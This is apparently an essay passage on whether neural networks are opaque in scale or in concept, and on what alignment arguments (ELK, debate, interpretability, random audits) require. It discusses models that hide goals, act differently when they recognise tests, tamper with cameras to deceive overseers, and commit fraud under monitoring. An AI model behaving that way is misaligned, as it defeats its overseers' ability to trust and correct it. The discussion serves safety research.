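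They changed ordinary training images very slightly so that an existing network would misclassify them, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the images simply looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a stricter version, they gave all the images in each class the same wrong label, so that a network relying on what people see would learn the wrong answers. A network trained on those images still got 44% of the normal photographs right.

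So the tiny changes contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features. Let $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of a pattern in image $x$. In simplified form, the pattern is useful but not robust if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]<0,$$

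where δ is any change small enough to escape notice.

In a simplified example, images have 10,000 pixels, each of which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The average pixel value is 0.05 in cat pictures and −0.05 in dog pictures, so a single pixel is little help in distinguishing them. But the pixels add up to around +500 for cats and −500 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so a network that uses the total will almost never be wrong. If someone darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 0.1, its total falls to about −500 and the network classifies it as a dog.

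People might never see this pattern, but they can understand it. The description "cat pictures are slightly brighter overall" is short and uses only familiar words, and a cheap light meter could detect the difference. People can't see infrared light either, yet they have a concept of it and build cameras that detect it. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues therefore shows that people fail to perceive a pattern, but not that they are unable to learn the concept.

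The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), asked whether we can learn about the world from such patterns, or only about how networks process images. A lens flare, for example, comes from the camera rather than the scene, but someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner thinks non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind or real regularities that humans can't make out. We would have to know which before using them in science.

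Later work has given more support to the idea that they are at least partly artefacts. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful, so some of them are just bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. In 2025 Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued that many adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have units. If so, a small change to an image could exploit interference between ordinary features, and there may be no alien concept to find.

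People are also somewhat sensitive to these changes. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture, altered so that a network would classify them differently, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The effect was small, but it suggests that some of these patterns also influence human vision. No one seems to have tried training people at length, with feedback and magnified images, to find out whether they can learn to classify pictures by non-robust features alone.

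### Do networks and brains end up with the same concepts?

People would not need to be taught a network's concepts if the network ended up with human ones anyway. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could decode many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. This is strong evidence that some concepts are useful enough for very different learners to discover. But the researchers were looking for human concepts, so their results don't show how many other concepts AlphaZero has.

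In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the much broader claim that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they get better, even if some learn from images and others from text. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used images with captions. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours according to each model and counted how many were on both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score, though far above chance, was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten.

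In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that part of the apparent convergence came from how people measured it. Wider and deeper networks tend to get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. After the researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled items, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models, but how close they were varied.

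Some differences between networks are superficial. McCann found that the activations of copies of a small language model matched after a rotation. But networks could share concepts that people lack. An adversarial image made for one classifier often fools others, so different networks probably share some non-robust features. We therefore also need evidence about people before concluding that they will understand what networks share.

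In *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared many vision networks with one another and with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The patterns that different networks shared matched the brain best, and fewer than ten of them per network accounted for most of the match. Patterns found in only one network matched the brain poorly.

In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues took natural images and sounds and, for each, generated another that produced nearly the same activations in a late layer of a network. If the network's concept of a dog were the same as ours, an image generated from a photo of a dog should look like a dog to us. For many networks, people couldn't recognise the generated images at all, and often other networks couldn't either. These networks were insensitive to differences that matter to people and often to other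 networks.

The two results are compatible, because networks and brains may share some broad patterns while each network also has peculiarities of its own. Those peculiarities are a problem for the view that networks use human concepts, but they aren't evidence that people couldn't learn to recognise them, since neither study tried to teach anyone. Chen and Bonner compared networks with brains, and Feather and colleagues tested what people recognise without training.

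### Proofs that an AI found first

Mathematicians got a different chance to learn from machines in 2026, when AI systems began to prove major conjectures. AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and within days other researchers had posted simpler proofs. People who simplify a proof have usually understood it, unless they used AI to simplify it. In November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

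A proof can be found before people fully understand it. Anthropic published its version of the refutation on Hexagon, a repository that labels papers by how well people understand them, and the paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". It appeared on 27 October, only eleven days after the model found the core algorithm, so the label records people's early understanding and doesn't show how much they could eventually understand.

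Mathematicians can also learn from a machine that a theorem is true without following the proof or learning the machine's concepts. Duede and Davey argue that a proof checker is enough to know this if people understand how the checker works, even if the network that wrote the proof is entirely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has verified both the refutation and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof.

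A checked proof is also unlikely to contain a concept like blick. In Lean, every new term must be defined using existing ones, and those definitions lead back to ideas that mathematicians already have. A proof can still be far too long to follow, or have too many layers of definitions for anyone to keep track of, but these are problems of scale.

A proof is an output, like a move in chess, and may not show how the network found it. Mathematicians often find a proof through analogies and hunches that they leave out when they write it up, and a network may have relied on features that appear nowhere in the proof's text. Someone who understands every line of the refutation knows why 3-SAT is easier than people thought, but may not know what led the model to try that approach.

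## Which sense of opacity each alignment argument needs

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many of the field's best-known arguments include the premise that nobody can see what a network is doing. Most of these arguments need only opacity of scale, and some would be weaker if networks were opaque in a deeper sense.

### Grown, not designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their argument starts from the way developers make networks, which Soares compares on the podcast Clearer Thinking to growing an organism. In outline:

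- Training rewards a network for what it does, and many different goals could lead it to do the same things in training.
- Nobody can tell from the weights which goals a network has.
- So developers could build a superhuman AI with goals they never intended, and find out only when it was too late to stop it.

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, because they wouldn't have put in a part without knowing what it did.

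They guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be, but they don't claim that networks are unreadable. They once told a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way to, which suggests they think networks can be understood. Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* likewise treats seeing how AIs work as one of the main goals of interpretability. So their argument requires only opacity of scale that lasts until somebody builds a superhuman AI. If the field's progress doubled every year, it would close a 50-fold gap in about 6 years and a 5,000-fold gap in about 12.

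One of the results that most impressed them also suggests that the difficulty is one of scale. In 2024 many chatbots said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce looked at which parts of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, were most active when it made this mistake. Some of these parts usually respond to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. The explanation is short and uses familiar ideas, but the researchers had to gather statistics on every activation in the model to find it. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

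The evidence suggests that nobody can read the goals of today's large models from their weights. But it may still be possible to check a goal that nobody designed. Nobody designed the heart, but in 1628 William Harvey explained that it pumps blood around the body.

Checking a network's goal may also take much less than knowing what every number in it means. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Three of four teams succeeded, and the fourth could only talk to the model. This is encouraging, but it was an easy version of the problem because people had put the goal there, it was simple to describe, and the successful teams could search the training data as well as the network.

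Yudkowsky and Soares add that reading what goes on inside an AI wouldn't by itself let anyone arrange it to their liking. So transparency wouldn't refute their whole argument, though it might give developers a reason to stop in time. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), critics of their book, say that a book with that title ought to be full of evidence. Opacity can't provide the missing evidence, because not knowing a network's goals is no reason to think they are bad. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very few possible goals would be good for humans, but that claim is about goals rather than opacity and needs its own support.

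### What a million clean tests can show

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to look inside a model to find out whether it deceives people or seeks power, because they can't rely on testing. A harmful behaviour may be too rare to turn up in tests, or the model may hide it. Amodei compares testing for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists.

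The limits of testing for rare failures are easy to calculate. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and it passes $n$ independent tests. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After a million tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that a model's failure rate is below about 3 in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The real number may be zero, but it would take three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one a day.

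Testers can tighten the bound by focusing on questions where the model fails more often. If failures are 1,000 times as common on certain hard questions as in ordinary use, a million tests on those questions without a failure lower the bound to 3 failures a day. But testers can't know that ratio without already knowing something about how the model fails.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently didn't. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests was 0%, but rose to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed its ability to recognise a test. A model that misbehaved 8% of the time, tested or not, would pass 1,000 tests in a row less than once in $10^{36}$ attempts. So a long run of clean results is almost conclusive evidence against that rate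 if the model can't recognise tests, but very weak evidence if it can. The 8% is also uncertain, because researchers suppressed the ability by changing the model's activations, which can cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it.

Amodei treats opacity as the obstacle and proposes to remove it, which can work only if opacity is no worse than a problem of scale. Judging by his figures, it seems to be a problem of scale. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. But if a model's deceitful plans had no short description, or used concepts like *blick*, nobody could read the scans from the "MRI for AI" he hopes for.

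A clean scan would also leave some doubt. Suppose one model in ten is deceitful, and a scan catches 90% of those and never flags an honest one. A clean scan then lowers the chance of deceit from 10% to about 1.1%. To measure that 90% detection rate, researchers also need deceitful models to test the scan on, and the ones they make themselves may be easier to catch.

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei puts more weight on prediction, arguing that someone who knows how a model works could in principle say what it would do in a situation nobody can test. ARC similarly hopes to use its estimates of a network's outputs to predict when a new input will lead to extreme behaviour, according to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*.

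Even if a network can be explained in principle, someone still has to explain it in time. In 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano is much more confident that explanations exist than that finding them is feasible.

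Other people have confused the different senses of opacity. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and later told the UK Parliament the same. The advances were real, but they had explained only small parts of a few models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had also made the claim to the US Senate, later acknowledged that it wasn't true.

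### Asking about the diamond

If a model has information that its developers lack, perhaps they can train it to report that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond to explain why this is difficult. An AI operates the vault by predicting what the camera will show after each possible plan, then carrying out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks perfect.

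To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense contain information about the tampering. So the developers train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases where people can be sure of the answer. A reporter could get all of these right either as a *direct translator*, which puts that information into human terms, or as a *human simulator*, which works out what a person who watched the video would believe. Both give the same answers in training, but when a plan fools the camera, the human simulator will say that the diamond is safe.

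The problem involves opacity because the developers can't look inside to see which reporter they have. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. This needn't involve any concept that humans lack. Christiano and colleagues stress that the facts in question are straightforward, since everyone understands what it means for a camera to show something that isn't happening. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, a short program could find the diamond by checking each point. The basic problem requires only that nobody knows where in the network to look or how to read what is there, which is opacity of scale.

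The problem is harder if the AI divides up the world very differently from us. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, about ARC's contest for solutions, calls this an "ontology mismatch" and considers mismatches of any severity. A natural approach, training for the simplest reporter that gives the right answers, favours the direct translator only if translating takes less code than simulating a person. If the diamond's position depended on millions of the AI's variables with no pattern among them, the direct translator could be longer than the human simulator, and training for simplicity would then produce the simulator. This version of the argument needs opacity of incompressibility only for the translation, not for the whole network.

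Opacity of concepts would matter if the AI did something that people could not conceive of but would object to if they could. We would then have no way to ask about the harm itself in our language. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is mostly about questions we can ask.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that training an AI with feedback that depends only on its behaviour can't guarantee that it will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. They describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those, but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, the honest answer is always the one they would judge to be true. An honest AI and one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts therefore earn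 the same reward, so training may produce either.

This problem can arise even when the AI has no private information. In another of their examples, a drone sends its laser measurements to both an AI and a person, but only the AI can make sense of them. Their proof doesn't depend on an ontology mismatch either, so the problem remains even if the AI and its developers divide up the world in the same way. But the theorem doesn't cover training that uses the network's internals. It also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a dishonest AI, and a method that usually produced honest ones would be very valuable.

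Good evidence supports the basic version of the problem. Probes can read many facts from a model's activations, but researchers have to fit the probes to labelled examples, and people label examples wrongly when a situation fools them. The evidence for severe mismatches is much weaker. Researchers found many human chess concepts even in AlphaZero, and nobody has shown that translating a simple fact, such as where an object is, takes a very long program.

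### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AIs through debate. One AI, Alice, defends an answer, and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob disputes a step in Alice's argument, Alice breaks that step into smaller ones, and they repeat this until a human judge can settle the dispute. If Alice's argument is a trillion-step calculation, halving the disputed part 40 times leaves a single step.

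Debate is a remedy for opacity of scale. It could work even when the calculation is incompressible, because the judge needs to understand only the disputed step, not a short account of the whole calculation. But it would fail with opacity of concepts, because if the dispute came down to whether a picture is blick, the judge would have no basis for deciding.

Debate works only if Bob can find a bad step in Alice's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with prime numbers. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows Bob that she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would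 have to factor the number to find one. Mathematicians had the same problem with $2^{67}-1$, which they knew from 1876 was not prime but couldn't factor until 1903.

This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had appeared in experiments by 2020. It is another case of opacity of scale, but it affects the AIs as well as the people, since Alice may not know where the flaw is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He gives each of Alice's claims a probability, and she has to choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she chose, and in the last round human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob says each has a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one,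 so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by only about 1 point. Alice earns points in proportion to the errors she identifies, so a flaw she can't find either is of little use to her.

Bob can provably hold his own on average with a limited amount of extra computing if Alice makes only a few claims in each round. With $q$ claims per round, the extra computing includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion when $q = 10$.

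An honest Alice also needs a *stable* argument to be sure of winning. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each of its claims is wrong with probability at most ε. A small ρ means the conclusion doesn't depend much on any one claim.

| Alice's argument | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, because two thirds of them do | 4 |
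| Most studies support a drug, because 50 out of 99 do | 50 |
| A theorem is true, because all 1,000 steps of its proof are correct | 1,000 |

This kind of debate therefore suits questions with plenty of overlapping evidence better than long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that people should distrust delicate arguments anyway when each step relies on fuzzy human judgement. If a correct argument is too delicate, Alice may lose, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in its main theorem. The version from July 2026 corrects it.)

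*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too unstable, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims at random to examine further. Suppose she says that two thirds of the studies support a drug when most don't. She must then be wrong about at least a sixth of all the studies. These are all among the two thirds she counts in the drug's favour, so if Bob picks one of that group at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim.

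In general his chance is at least 1/ρ in each round. With 99 claims in each round, three rounds and ρ = 4, he would catch a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

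The experimental evidence for debate is less impressive. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive results come from experiments where the judge can't see the reference material, and that a liar can win by being more convincing. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts it has learned and they haven't. Alice can't give the judge a missing fact just by breaking her argument into smaller steps. This still isn't opacity of concepts, because the judge could understand the fact.

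### From "not yet" to "never"

Some writers claim that nobody could ever verify that an AI is aligned. This claim needs a much stronger premise, that the alignment of a particular network is unknowable in principle. Yampolskiy and others argue from Rice's theorem and similar results, but those results show only that no single method can be right about every program, so they don't establish the premise. Friedl and colleagues don't establish it either, because they consider only training that depends on behaviour.

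There is better support for the narrower claim that someone may be able to use cryptography to deliberately hide a network's behaviour from every efficient inspection. This is a good reason to be careful with networks from people we don't trust, but it doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such networks. Defining "verify" as "prove with complete certainty" is also too strict, because no bridge has ever met that standard.

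People also conclude, without any theorem, that nobody can ever know what a network does because nobody can read it today. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that networks were inscrutable black boxes. Researchers then found a unit in an image classifier that detects cars partly by responding to wheels at the bottom.

In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton argued that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have found them long ago. The failure to find such rules is reasonable evidence that they are hard to find, but weaker evidence that they don't exist. Nobody had described the Pizza method of addition either, until researchers found it in a network. To conclude that nobody will ever find simple rules, we need a reason to think that more time and better tools wouldn't help.

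### Hopeless, or just unnecessary

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should put less effort into reverse-engineering networks. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people would like an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, they suggest, we might not have needed such a large model. They also warn that a summary leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

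Nobody needs a single paragraph that explains everything in a terabyte file, and it would be astonishing if one existed, since a terabyte is a billion kilobytes. The mistake about 9.11 has a one-sentence explanation, and a library of such explanations could be useful even if nobody could read all of it. Understanding would be hopeless only if individual questions had no short answers, or if the answers were too hard to find with any tools people could build, and the size of the file doesn't establish either.

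Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. In another study, researchers took months to find the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in a single task, and their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. These results are good reasons to put less money into methods like these, but weak reasons to think the goal is impossible, because we would also expect about a decade of disappointing results if the problem were just very large.

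Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead of tracing circuits. This method looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. It may work well in practice, but a single pattern for honesty is an even shorter summary of a model than a circuit, so their warning about rare cases applies to it too.

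Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind makes a more modest argument, which needs only opacity of scale. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows that full reverse-engineering might succeed with enough time and investment, but the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. Partial tools can be very simple. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet's recognition of tests most effectively with a direction they got from a single pair of prompts.

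A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important breakthroughs rarely start with a plan for how they will be useful, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin writing one. Partial tools may also stop working as AI improves. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's search for explanations as a backup.

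### A check that misses 95% of frauds

A partial tool can be enough if people know how often it fails and can tolerate those failures. Suppose an AI agent makes a company's payments, none of them above 1,000 dollars, and nobody knows how the agent works. An investigator can always tell whether a payment is fraudulent, but has time to check only 5% of them. The company picks these at random after the agent requests them and before the money goes out. If the investigator finds a fraud, the company blocks the payment and switches the agent off.

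Each fraudulent payment has a 95% chance of getting through. The chance that all $k$ payments get through is $0.95^k$, or about 60% for 10 payments, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. If the agent keeps trying, an average of 19 get through before the investigator catches one, so the company's expected loss is at most 19,000 dollars. The company can calculate this without knowing why the agent steals or what concepts it uses to do so.

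The error rate is reliable because the company sets it. The agent can't lower its risk by recognising a check, since it has to act before the company chooses which payments to check. An error rate measured on past cases is less reliable. Nanda's team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

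*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar principle to people deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. They accept it only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. The chatbot's replies can influence which questions the person asks next, so that limit must hold whatever has been said so far.

The company can rely on this check because each fraud costs little and the investigator recognises fraud on sight. If a single action could kill millions of people, a 95% chance of missing it would be unacceptable, and so would a 1% chance. Random checks also fail if people can't recognise a harmful action when they see it.

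| Argument | What it needs | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Developers grow networks, so nobody can check their goals | Opacity of scale that lasts until someone builds superhuman AI | Strong for today's large models, uncertain for later ones |
| Tests can't rule out rare or hidden misconduct, so developers must read the internals | Opacity of scale and nothing deeper, or reading won't help | Strong on the limits of tests, weak on whether reading will be reliable in time |
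| An AI may not tell us what it knows | Opacity of scale, or for the hardest version, no short translation into human terms | Good for the basic version, little for the hardest |
| A debate can fail because neither AI can find the flaw | Opacity of scale for the AIs as well as for people | Good, though newer protocols help when arguments are stable |
| Nobody can ever verify alignment | A particular network's alignment is unknowable in principle | None for ordinary trained networks |
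| Full understanding is hopeless | No short answers to individual questions, or none that any tools could find | Not established |
| Partial tools are enough | No particular sense of opacity, but a known error rate and affordable failures | Good for small, recognisable harms, poor for catastrophic ones |
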